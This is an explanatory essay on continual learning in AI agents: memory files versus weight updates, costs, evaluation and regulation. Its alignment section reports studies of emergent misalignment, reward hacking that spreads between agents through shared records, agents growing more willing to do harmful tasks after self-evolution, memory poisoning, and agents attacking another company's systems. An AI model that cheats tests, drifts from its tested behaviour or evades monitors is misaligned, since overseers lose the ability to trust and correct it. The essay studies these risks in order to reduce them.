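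Training did better in a different kind of test. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) used artificial languages whose strings follow fixed grammatical rules. Fine-tuned models were better at judging new strings from the language they had been taught. Results varied widely between models with in-context learning, but little with fine-tuning. The main comparison stopped at 32 examples because some models couldn't fit more in their context windows. Training may therefore suit narrow, regular tasks with plenty of examples, while reading may suit a few facts that the model has to use flexibly.

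*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a small model, as its tasks changed. In one test, the model learned to use tools, then to answer finance questions, then biology questions. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt to improve it, raised the finance score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. SDFT, which trains the weights, was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting level.

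The result was different when the researchers taught the model facts that had changed on Wikipedia and tested whether it still knew facts that had not. On a scale from 0 to 1, SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, at 0.24, and its score on the unchanged facts fell less, from 0.32 to 0.26.

The paper concludes that prompts alone are not enough in most of these situations. But GEPA carried a single prompt from one stage to the next, so the result doesn't rule out better tools. A harness could save the finance prompt in its own file and load it for finance questions, and a database could replace an outdated fact without changing any other. The paper tested neither of these tools. In a test with a simulated Gmail, where each step depended on the last, a playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step tasks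 from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training the 8-billion-weight model on a stronger agent's work raised its success on those tasks from zero to 40%.

### Using a lot of connected material at once

Saved notes help only if the model can use what it reads. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, placed unrelated words on a hidden grid and showed models a long random walk from word to neighbouring word. The models' internal activity came to reflect the grid's layout. The models then saw examples of a rule, such as "move two squares down", and had to apply it to another word. Open models got about 40% right on a four-by-four grid. When given each word's coordinates instead, some models scored above 75%. The models had formed a map of the grid but often failed to use it. Leading reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, used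 it successfully only some of the time.

The result supports both sides. An agent may absorb a pattern from its records and still fail to act on it, but a good note helps a great deal by stating the pattern plainly.

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more realistic material. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing new knowledge, such as the laws of a fictional country or the manual for an invented product, and set 1,899 tasks that depended on them. Ten leading models of the time solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The models did worst, at 11.8%, when they had to find laws in data or reason about a simulated environment. The contexts averaged about 10,000 tokens, so running out of space was not the usual problem.

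These scores are old and make the models look weaker than they were. The tasks average 16.6 requirements each. If a model must meet all of them and has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, it will solve only about 17% of the tasks. Dou and colleagues also did not train any model on the same material, so the low scores don't show that changing the weights would have helped.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes one experiment, by Behrouz and colleagues, that compares in-context learning with weight updates. A model had to learn to translate Manchu and then Kalamang from material it read. With ordinary in-context learning, it lost much of its ability in Manchu once Kalamang was added. With three sets of weights that updated at different speeds as it read, it kept almost all of that ability. This is the most direct evidence that weight changes help a model keep a large,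 interconnected body of new knowledge. However, the model was small, and an agent could also have kept separate files for the two languages and opened only the one it needed.

### What separate weights would cost

A chip has to load a model's weights from memory to produce each token. Providers save money by having many conversations share each load, a practice called batching. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it produces more than 2,400 sequences at once. A firm running 600 sequences on its own version of the weights would use about a quarter of the computing power it pays for. Patel thinks the cost per token could be over 100 times higher for one person with one conversation.

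Storage adds to the bill. At one byte per weight, every separate copy of a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte.

These costs apply in full only if each customer needs a complete set of new weights. With LoRA, customers share the main model and each adds a small adapter, which Transformer says needs only as much memory as a short iPhone video. But Transformer also says adapters can't handle large changes in skill, and compares them to sticky notes in a cookbook, which would never turn it into a motorcycle repair manual. The lessons an adapter can store may therefore be ones that a written note could mostly cover.

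A large firm may still find the expense worthwhile. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares it with the $200,000 or more that companies pay a senior engineer each year. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* reports that the start-up Engram wants to put a team's knowledge in the weights, so that a model knows the company as well as someone who has worked there for several years. Engram's founders have a financial interest in the idea, but large teams are the right customers because they have enough simultaneous work to keep the chips busy.

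### Which abilities need new weights?

For factual memory, the evidence favors separate tools over changing the weights. A database can store a new fact immediately and replace it later without disturbing the rest. Training can teach a model that A is B without teaching it that B is A, and it can damage other facts the model has learned. Tools still fail at finding and combining facts, but better search addresses this more directly than changing the weights.

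Most preference updating doesn't need weight changes either. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that memory, LoRA and occasional fine-tuning can handle the kind of preferences Patel complains about. In the OpenClaw-RL experiment, notes worked about as well as per-user training, which supports his claim about memory. A preference that the user can't put into words, such as Patel's sense of what makes a good clip, is harder to save and closer to a skill.

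Learning from sparse or delayed feedback depends mainly on finding out which action caused the result, and changing the weights does not solve that. Changing them may have an advantage when the lesson is a faint pattern spread over thousands of results. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested this by training models, year by year, to predict from companies' annual reports whether their shares would rise over the next 30 days. SDFT reached about 62% on later years, while the methods that rewrote prompts got worse on those years. But SDFT stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, on the years it had already trained on. If most shares rose in the later years, a model could have reached 62% by mostly predicting rises.

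The case for changing weights is stronger for learning skills, though only for some skills. In MetaClaw's file-editing tasks, training helped where new skill files did not. But agents with frozen weights improved a great deal at chess by writing notes and programs. Training seems most useful when a model has the instructions but doesn't follow them reliably, and it may be less necessary for a stronger model.

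The case for consolidation is strongest when there is a lot of new knowledge and it is closely connected, as in the Talkie thought experiment. The translation test also supports this. But a single rule, such as the one about split deliveries, fits in one line of a skill file and needs no training.

A fair experiment on consolidation would use an invented field, so that no model has read about it, such as the complete accounting law of a fictional country, with several million tokens of cases. One copy of a leading model would keep the cases in files, with good search and permission to write programs. A second would train on the cases and on its own inferences from them, and a third would do both. All three would have the same computing budget. The researchers would then set problems that require two, five or ten rules at once. If the first copy fell further behind the others as the number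 of rules grew, even with the right rules in its context, that would show that training the weights adds something files can't provide. Repeating the test with a larger model would show whether the gap closes with scale, as Lambert expects.

To test skill, the same three copies could do one kind of task a hundred times. To test learning from delayed feedback, all three would receive the same audit months after the work. If none could trace the error, the problem would be credit assignment rather than where the system stores its lessons.

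## Which kinds of learning carry the most risk for alignment and oversight?

Even if training could teach an agent more than files could, a developer might still prefer files because people can read them and delete what is wrong. AI alignment means making a system pursue what its developers and users intend, and oversight means being able to notice and correct it when it doesn't. Both get harder if a system keeps learning while in use, because it may stop behaving like the version its developer tested.

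The table compares the five abilities on four properties that affect this risk. Its entries apply to a system that keeps facts and preferences in notes and skills in files, and whose weights change through consolidation and learning from late results.

| Ability | Can people read what it learned? | Can they undo it? | How far could behaviour move from the tested version? | Does it spread between copies? |
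|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual memory | Yes | Yes, by deleting the entry | Usually a little | Only through shared files |
| Preference updating | Yes, though inferred wishes may be vague | Yes, by editing the note | Moderately, for example towards flattery | Rarely, if each user has separate notes |
| Skill acquisition | Mostly, but code takes effort to check | Yes, unless other tools depend on it | Far, because a skill can take actions | Easily, because people share skill files |
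| Consolidation | No | Only by restoring older weights | Far | To every copy with the new weights |
| Learning from sparse or delayed feedback | They can read the reward, but not the lesson | Only by restoring older weights | Furthest, if the reward is flawed | To every copy with the new weights |

The risk depends more on where a system stores a lesson than on which ability produced it. If the invoice agent writes its rule about split deliveries in a skill file, an accountant can delete the rule in a minute. If the firm trains the same rule into the weights, the only dependable way to remove it is to restore an older copy of the model, which loses everything the model has learned since. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) notes that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights, and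 compares the task to brain surgery.

In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Subramani and colleagues describe three ways a system's goals could change after release. It could train on rewards that its developer did not choose, reflect on its goals and save the conclusions, or pick up goals from other copies through shared memory. They think all three are much more dangerous if people cannot read the updates and nothing limits how far the system can drift.

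### Rewards that the developer did not choose

A developer can remove tasks that reward cheating and add training in good behaviour before release, but afterwards the tasks come from customers, and the reward is whatever counts as success in their work. Subramani and colleagues compare this with the way jobs change people. Someone paid by the hour may become less honest about how they spend their time, and a salesperson may get better at manipulating people. If the firm rewarded its invoice agent for closing disputes quickly, the agent might learn to pay doubtful claims.

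Cursor's Composer and OpenAI's GPT-4o have already learned unwanted behaviour from users' reactions. It is harder to predict whether a bad lesson would stay confined to the job where the model learned it. A model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes behaves badly in unrelated situations too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In early demonstrations, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. Anthropic found a similar effect in models that had learned reward hacking in its own training environments, as Golechha, Black and Bloom describe in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Harmless habits can spread as well. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that began talking about goblins more often after its developer rewarded a "Nerdy" personality.

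Researchers disagree about why narrow training can cause broad misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), some think the training strengthens a bad character that the model could already imitate. Others think the model infers a bad intention from the examples, or that something in the training process favours broad changes.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) gives some reassurance, because only 2 of the 12 open models it tested became misaligned consistently. In most cases, stopping training early prevented the problem and kept over 90% of the performance on the new task. But the affected models were among the largest, with over 200 billion weights. A system that learns as long as people use it also has no natural stopping point, so someone would have to test each update and be ready to discard it.

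Agents can drift in this way even when their weights are fixed. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents practise harmless web and household tasks and save what they learned as text. After practice, all seven models carried out more harmful requests on all three tests. On one test, the share of harmful requests carried out rose from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o. Adding the same amount of ordinary instructions raised GPT-4o's rate by only one percentage point, so the extra length of the text does not explain the increase.

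Zhao and colleagues think the records taught the agents how to finish tasks but not when to refuse them. Adding records of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then refused more harmless requests. An inspector would have found nothing wrong with any of the original records, so people may be able to read a whole memory and still miss how it changes an agent's behaviour. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported that agents became less safe as their memories grew, even when they ran on leading models of the time.

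Skills seem riskier than other saved text. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) let a simulated personal assistant revise its standing rules, its memory procedures, or its tools and skills. They searched for later tasks on which it did harm but an unrevised copy did not. They found such harm in 55.8% of the final tests for tools and skills, 38.8% for standing rules and 37.1% for memory. These rates are higher than ordinary use would produce, because the search selected for failures. Across all tasks tried during the search, revised agents failed 32% of the time, compared with 24% for unrevised ones.

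One assistant wrote itself a tool that left private details visible unless told to hide them. Such a defect is hard to catch because the agent's reasoning can seem fine even when the tool causes harm. In tests on one model, a monitor that read the agent's reasoning prevented about 90% of the harm from rules and memory, but only 55% of the harm from tools. Firms would still have a reason to allow such learning, since it raised the share of tasks completed from 36% to 47%.

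### Would an agent revise its own goals?

Subramani and colleagues also worry about what Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, calls value systematization, which means coming to see one's existing values as special cases of a simpler, broader value. For example, someone with ordinary moral views who becomes a utilitarian may decide that honesty matters only because it increases welfare. The change may have admirable results, such as more concern for animals, or terrible ones, such as a willingness to kill to end suffering.

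An agent could start to reflect on its values when two of its goals conflict, such as being helpful and being honest, and it has to rank them, or when nobody has told it what people want in a given situation. Some developers encourage this reflection. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the values the company hopes Claude will have, invites Claude to examine those values and say if it disagrees. An agent with memory can save its conclusions, and other copies of the agent may read them.

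Several researchers disagree with this prediction. They argue that an agent can think about how to achieve a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile, and that developers can train it not to question its instructions. Good training might also give it values that it would still endorse after reflection. Subramani and colleagues reply that planning involves asking whether a smaller goal is worth pursuing, so any capable agent will have some practice at questioning goals. They admit it is less obvious that an agent would also question its highest goals.

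This admission weakens their argument. The invoice agent often has to decide whether another search is worth the time, but that gives it no particular reason to ask whether it should be working for the firm. The case for value systematization also relies mostly on comparisons with people, whereas researchers have run experiments on the effects of training and saved experience. They could test value systematization by giving an agent two values that often conflict in its work, letting it save its reflections over hundreds of tasks, and comparing its choices with those of a copy whose reflections they delete each day.

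### How behaviour spreads between copies

The best evidence on spread is about cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not do the task properly. Only 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when they worked alone.

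Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work, even though the weights were the same throughout. Rejecting cheats reduced the cheating but did not stop it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who saw them in the record still cheated.

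Agents may have cheated partly because the record gave them a method. Every honest solution had failed, and the cheat was code that passed. But agents also cheated on a new problem, where there was nothing to copy. Of those that continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In this experiment, the habit carried over much less through notes than through the full conversation.

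A single agent with a log of its own work could have the same problem. When the record presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated.

The results depended heavily on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, the share cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but on another problem none of 3,055 agents cheated. A warning from an honest teammate was followed by less cheating if it came before the record marked the cheat as accepted (20% of agents cheated) than if it came after (82%). A firm should therefore check work thoroughly before marking it as accepted in a memory that other agents use.

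Beliefs can also spread through memory files. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put an agent with a mission to spread a belief into a team of six coding agents. In one run, the team started a whale conservation project and recorded it in their memory files. Harmful beliefs generally spread less well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted a belief in AI supremacy that spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash. A brief warning made agents almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

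One incident suggests that agents can influence one another outside experiments. In August 2026, OpenAI described how its agents had left messages for one another while attacking the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson reports that one agent justified continuing by pointing out that its peers were doing the same. But Anderson notes that agents probably found the messages only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the messages changed their behaviour.

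The goals most likely to spread between copies of an AI might also be the most dangerous. Subramani and colleagues cite Alex Mallen's argument that an agent seeking lasting influence has a reason to pass its goals on to other copies, unlike one that only wants to finish processing invoices.

People can exploit shared memory by planting false records or harmful instructions in it. An agent that saves a malicious message may act on it for months. *MemEvoBench* (2026), which tests 36 types of such risk, also warns that small biases in a memory can grow into regular errors if feedback keeps rewarding them. A firm can reduce the danger by recording where each entry came from and restricting who can add instructions.

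### Testing a system that keeps changing

Testing a frozen model before release is useful because customers then use the same model that was tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that instead keeps learning from what satisfies its users. Many people who object to a refusal have a good reason for their request, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less. After six months, the results of its original refusal test no longer match its behavior, even though nobody has attacked it.

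An agent's memory after six months at a firm would reflect a long chain of connected events, so testers would find it hard to simulate with an invented memory before release. Testing every copy after every lesson would cost too much.

An ordinary test examines a system only at release. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing trajectories instead, meaning the ways a system's behaviour changes over a long series of experiences.

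1. Evaluators run many copies through long simulated histories. Some contain ordinary work, some contain attempts to corrupt the system, and in some the system chooses what to do next.
2. At regular intervals, the evaluators pause the learning and test each copy's abilities and its tendencies, such as how often it refuses harmful requests.
3. They use the results to train a monitor that predicts how a copy's behaviour will change, given its current state and likely experiences.
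4. After release, the monitor looks for copies that are heading towards bad behaviour, so that the developer can pause or reverse their learning.

Pacchiardi and colleagues admit that this may fail for two reasons familiar from the study of complex systems. One is chaos, in which a tiny initial difference $\delta_0$ between two copies grows exponentially:

$$\delta_t \approx \delta_0 e^{\lambda t}, \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

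If the difference doubled every ten sessions, measuring a copy's state a thousand times more precisely would extend a reliable forecast by only about 100 sessions. Weather forecasts are limited in the same way.

The other obstacle is that a system may settle into any of several stable patterns of behaviour, and the simulated histories may never lead to the bad ones. Suppose one history in 1,000 leads to a bad pattern. A test of 300 histories would have a 74% chance of missing it, but if a million copies were in use, about 1,000 of them would develop it. Testing can prove that a bad pattern exists but can't rule one out, however many histories it covers.

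Nobody yet knows how serious these obstacles are for real agents, so Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to start with today's systems. They also suggest designs that would be easier to test, such as limiting how much a copy learns before its next test, or using a learning rule that makes small differences between copies shrink over time. Such a rule would make forecasts easier, but the agent would also lose early experiences, including facts it should keep. The rule might suit a model's general tendencies better than its record of suppliers' terms.

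### When does an updated model count as new?

Much AI regulation has a similar problem because it treats a model as a finished product. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, points out that parts of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do at release, and it becomes less reliable if the model gains abilities in use. An audit can also go out of date as the model learns.

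Requiring a new audit for each new version is hard to apply to a model that changes a little with every interaction, because it has no clear versions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative asks whether a model would count as new after a million interactions, or after ten million. It suggests that regulators could require a new test once a model drifts beyond a set limit from its tested state.

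Any limit regulators set on drift in a model's behaviour should include separate tests of the most dangerous requests, however rare they are. If the model's behaviour changed completely on 1 in 10,000 requests, such as those for help with a weapon, but stayed the same on the rest, its average behaviour would hardly change.

It is also unclear who should be liable for what a model learns. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that trains a model not to discriminate and a software company that adapts it for insurers. An insurance agent then uses it every day and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate illegally. The agent caused the change but is probably the least able to detect or prevent it. A log of what the model learned, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also proposes, would help a court work out what happened. If the model stores what it learns as written notes, the court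 might find the note that caused the discrimination, but if learning changes the model's weights, the court might know only which conversations the model had trained on.

### Which abilities could developers add at low risk?

Learning could also improve oversight. People can read an agent's saved text to see what it knows and what it is doing, and an honest agent that remembers its past actions can explain them better. A commenter on *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal its values more reliably than its answers do. This is worth testing, but an agent that knew people read its notes could choose notes that make a good impression.

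Developers could also correct bad habits soon after they appear. Subramani and colleagues suggest giving a model a little character training each day before it returns to work, to teach it the values its developer wants. They are cautiously optimistic that better character training will limit drift, but acknowledge that a method that works well for teaching skills may work less well for teaching values.

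Written memories carry their own risks. *Thought Virus* found that one agent's bias could spread through a network of six agents in text unrelated to the bias, so a reader might not notice it. The bias weakened as it spread but did not disappear. Files are also easier to copy than weights, and an agent that kept everything it had learned in files could pass all of it to a new copy.

Factual memory could be added at low risk if each entry has a date, a source and a limit on who can see it. Most preferences could also be added at low risk if they can't override rules such as honesty towards auditors, and if the notes include the assistant's corrections along with the user's opinions, which reduces flattery. Skills need more care, so a firm should review new scripts as it would an employee's code, and its tests should include requests that the agent ought to refuse.

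Consolidation carries little extra risk when its result is a written rule that people can check. If the lesson has to go into the weights, a developer can collect lessons from many users, train a new version and test it before release. Customers would wait longer for improvements, but they would still be using a version the developer had tested.

Learning from delayed results can be fairly safe too, if the invoice agent traces the audit finding to January's entries and proposes a new rule for an accountant to approve. Letting it update its own weights to increase a metric such as yearly savings would be much riskier. It might learn to delay payments or hide disputes, and the firm might not find out until suppliers stopped delivering.

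## Do the achievements of frozen models refute the bottleneck claim?

An agent with fixed weights is easier to test and correct. How much a developer gives up by fixing them depends on what frozen models can do, and in 2026 they did a great deal. In November, for example, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Whether such results refute the bottleneck claim depends on the version of the claim.

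### Three versions of the claim

People who call continual learning a bottleneck may mean any of three things, and it is possible to accept one and reject the others.

| Without continual learning, AI cannot | What would count against this | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| be economically important | Firms pay a great deal for the work of frozen models, or it clearly speeds up an industry | High test scores |
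| replace a typical worker | A frozen agent does one whole job for a year as well as a person hired the same day, with nobody rewriting its instructions | A hard task finished once |
| do original research | A frozen model finds an important result that nobody knew | A result it could have copied from its training text |

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, used revenue to test what models can do. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and Patel put AI companies' revenue about 10,000 times lower. He concluded that the models were nowhere near as capable as the workers. Revenue is a crude test because it doesn't show which ability is missing and because competition can push prices far below what the work is worth.

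A test of whether an agent can replace a worker has to last long enough for learning to matter. The invoice agent would have to work from January to June, handling the new payment terms, the shorter report and the audit, without an accountant updating its skill files.

### What frozen models did in 2026

No developer has announced a general-purpose model whose weights learn from each user's work, so the successes below are evidence about what AI can do without such learning.

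Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. It was 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. A few weeks earlier, an OpenAI system had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

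Software engineers got results on a similar scale. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, into the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines, and the job took 11 days with one engineer supervising.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) covers more ordinary work. In October, the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

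An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person redoes the task whenever the agent has failed. With a 46% success rate, the person spends an average of

$$0.5 + 0.54 \times 3 \approx 2.1 \text{ hours},$$

which saves about 30% of the time. With a 25% success rate, the saving is only 8%. In both cases the firm still needs someone who can do the whole task.

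It is now hard to argue that frozen models can't be economically important. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, though OpenAI presumably pays less to run its own models. After three months inside Anthropic, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration (cited in Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

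### Prior knowledge, one long run or human guidance

These successes could have come from what the models knew beforehand, from what they learned during one long run, or from people who carried lessons from one attempt to the next. In the last case, people supplied the ability that Patel thinks models lack.

Prior knowledge helped. Patel thinks AI is good at mathematics because it is extremely persistent and can connect ideas from many fields. Claude already knew both of Bun's programming languages, and the old program showed what the new one had to do.

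The length of the Riemann proof suggests that Claude also built on its own work during the project. At ten tokens a line, 17.4 million lines would come to 174 million tokens, far more than a model can read at once, so the system must have stored finished steps outside the model and used them later. Lean is unusually well suited to this because once a computer has checked an intermediate result, the model can rely on its statement without rereading the proof. Losing the reasons for earlier steps, which spoiled some of Patel's sessions with Claude Code, therefore does little harm.

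People also contributed to these achievements. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Sumner created Bun and knew it far better than a new employee would. To separate the effect of the system's notes from that of expert guidance, someone could repeat a project with the notes cleared every day, and then again with the notes but no expert guide.

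OpenAI's agents did their tasks unaided, but people chose and assigned the tasks. Newer models, better harnesses and researchers' growing sense of what to delegate could all have helped raise the success rate from 23% to 46%. None of these would mean that an agent had learned on the job. The agents might have scored low on serving code because they lacked unwritten knowledge of OpenAI's own systems, or because the work is harder. OpenAI could test this by giving the same tasks to skilled engineers in their first week. If the engineers also failed most of the tasks, a lack of local knowledge would be the likelier explanation.

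The Riemann proof refutes the claim about original research if research means answering a question someone has already asked. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. Both points are fair, but Ord's kind of research is closer to Byrnes's example of spending years building a new field, and these results don't test whether AI can do that.

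They don't test the claim about replacing workers either, because each project had a stated goal and an end. Patel's own show provides a weaker but more relevant example. In a paid sponsor message in September 2026, he said that an assistant called Grok Bot matches his notes to a rough cut, suggests edits using a file of his preferences, and picks out clips. This is the kind of work he wrote about in 2025. An advertisement is poor evidence of quality, and even in this one the assistant helps the editors without replacing them.

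### Is something else holding agents back?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded to Patel's original essay in 2025. He agreed that learning on the job is very useful, and doubted that AI would automate most white-collar work without further progress. But he thought something else limited AI on most useful tasks. In software engineering, for example, agents could not match people given three hours for a task, usually because the agents got confused or worked badly on their own. He also thought that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably handle Patel's podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet made this easy to use.

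The Bun port supports this diagnosis for software. About a year after Greenblatt wrote, a frozen model could translate half a million lines of code, so a lack of weight-level learning can't have been what held agents back on shorter jobs. But once agents no longer get confused, that lack may start to limit them on longer jobs, where an agent may do well for a week and then fall behind a colleague who keeps improving.

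Greenblatt also argues that the missing learning is a matter of degree. In his view, people learn at work mainly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting after very few examples. Reinforcement learning does something similar, but current AI is worse than people at judging its own work reliably, even when it is being trained to earn a good judgement. It is also less sample-efficient, meaning that it learns less from each example.

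Companies can partly make up for poor sample efficiency by using more computing power and more practice tasks, and by running many copies of a model they train once. Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations in a lifetime, and that companies would soon use $10^{27}$ to train a model, over 3,000 times as many. He argued that if AI learned as much as the best people do from the same amount of computation, it would already be vastly superhuman. AI could therefore become very useful well before it reaches human efficiency.

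When a commenter asked for evidence that reinforcement learning was becoming more sample-efficient, Greenblatt admitted that little was public. He inferred progress from the companies' strong incentive to achieve it and from many research papers, whose results he did not fully trust.

A difference of degree can also determine whether a system is usable. The invoice agent sees about 30 disputes in six months. If it needed 3,000 to learn what an accountant learns from 30, it would take 50 years to see enough of them. Data from other firms would help only with patterns those firms share with this one.

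### Judgement learned in place

In a December 2025 essay, Patel describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that this was a textbook image classification problem, so they could easily train a model to do it. Patel thought this missed the point, because a laboratory won't build a training programme for the way it prepares slides and then another for the next small task. People are valuable because they can learn a hundred such judgements without anyone building a programme for each.

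Patel also saw a contradiction in AI companies paying for practice environments that taught models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel. If models would soon learn on the job, he argued, this training was pointless, and if they wouldn't, AGI was not close. But the training could be sensible even if models would soon learn on the job, because, as Patel accepted, it makes sense to teach common tools once and share the skill among all copies of a model. His stronger point is that most jobs also depend on company-specific skills, which nobody can teach in advance.

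The seriousness of that problem depends partly on cost. Suppose a classifier for one laboratory's slides costs $20,000 to build and saves $2 a slide. The laboratory would need 10,000 slides to recover its money. If an agent could build the classifier for $200, the laboratory would need only 100. The coding ability that frozen models showed in 2026 therefore weakens Patel's objection for tasks like this one, although the biologist would still have to label some examples.

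For other skills, cheaper programming is not enough. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, Patel argued that current training requires tasks a model can repeat many times and answers a computer can check. A thousand copies of an agent can practise on identical copies of a program, but Amazon would block a thousand bots testing its checkout page. Although developers can build imitation websites, they can't rerun a court case or an election thousands of times to find out which decision determined the outcome. Patel left open whether enough practice on repeatable tasks would teach a model to learn quickly in any situation.

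Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, makes a related distinction. In his view, broader training could even out models' abilities without a practice environment for every skill, but it would not solve what he calls the "first day on the job" problem of adapting to a particular workplace. He thinks an agent would need reinforcement learning aimed at the obscure things it meets there to do that. He expects very long context to arrive sooner, and regards it as a different achievement.

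For the invoice agent, broader training might include the accounting rule for repairs and the usual causes of disputes. It would not include which clerk at the paper firm answers emails, or which of the manager's requests are urgent. Notes can record both, so Nesov's distinction does not by itself show that the agent needs reinforcement learning. The harder cases are judgements that an experienced colleague makes well but can't explain.

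Nesov also expected broadly trained models to lack the deep skills needed for a particular difficult problem. The mathematical results of 2026 count against that part of his argument, at least where a computer can check each step.

### What Patel changed in November 2026

In December 2025 Patel thought it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn could work out how to build AGI. By November 2026 he had largely changed his mind. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field soon afterwards.

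The main reason was mathematics, where models had gone from struggling with high-school competitions to solving famous open problems in about two years. Patel thinks AI research will suit them even better. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, but AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method trains a better model, which they can measure. Many advances also come from combining known ideas. Patel cites his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, who argues that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

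Continual learning still figures in his argument. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that models are still less productive because they lack some learning abilities, and that they remain worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, but "it can't be my video editor". However, he now expects things to happen in a different order.

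1. Frozen models become excellent at tasks with a clear goal and a reliable check.
2. Enough of AI research consists of such tasks for these models to automate it.
3. The automated researchers find better ways to build and train AI, including ways to learn from experience.
4. The resulting systems can learn ordinary jobs.

Continual learning is therefore still a bottleneck for the video editor's job, but Patel no longer thinks people have to solve it before AI research can speed up. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project takes a similar view in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He expects limits such as the need for huge amounts of data to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI does the research. In the same discussion, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind doubts that better AI could speed up research that much if the supply of computing power and real-world data stayed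 fixed.

The second step is also uncertain. AI research is itself a job, and OpenAI's agents still fail at many parts of it. John Schulman pointed out in September that a model can write far more code than a person without making that person 100 times more productive. If people still had to do a fifth of the work at their old speed, the whole job could go at most five times faster. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, experience mostly helped research agents start faster, with little sign that they became better researchers.

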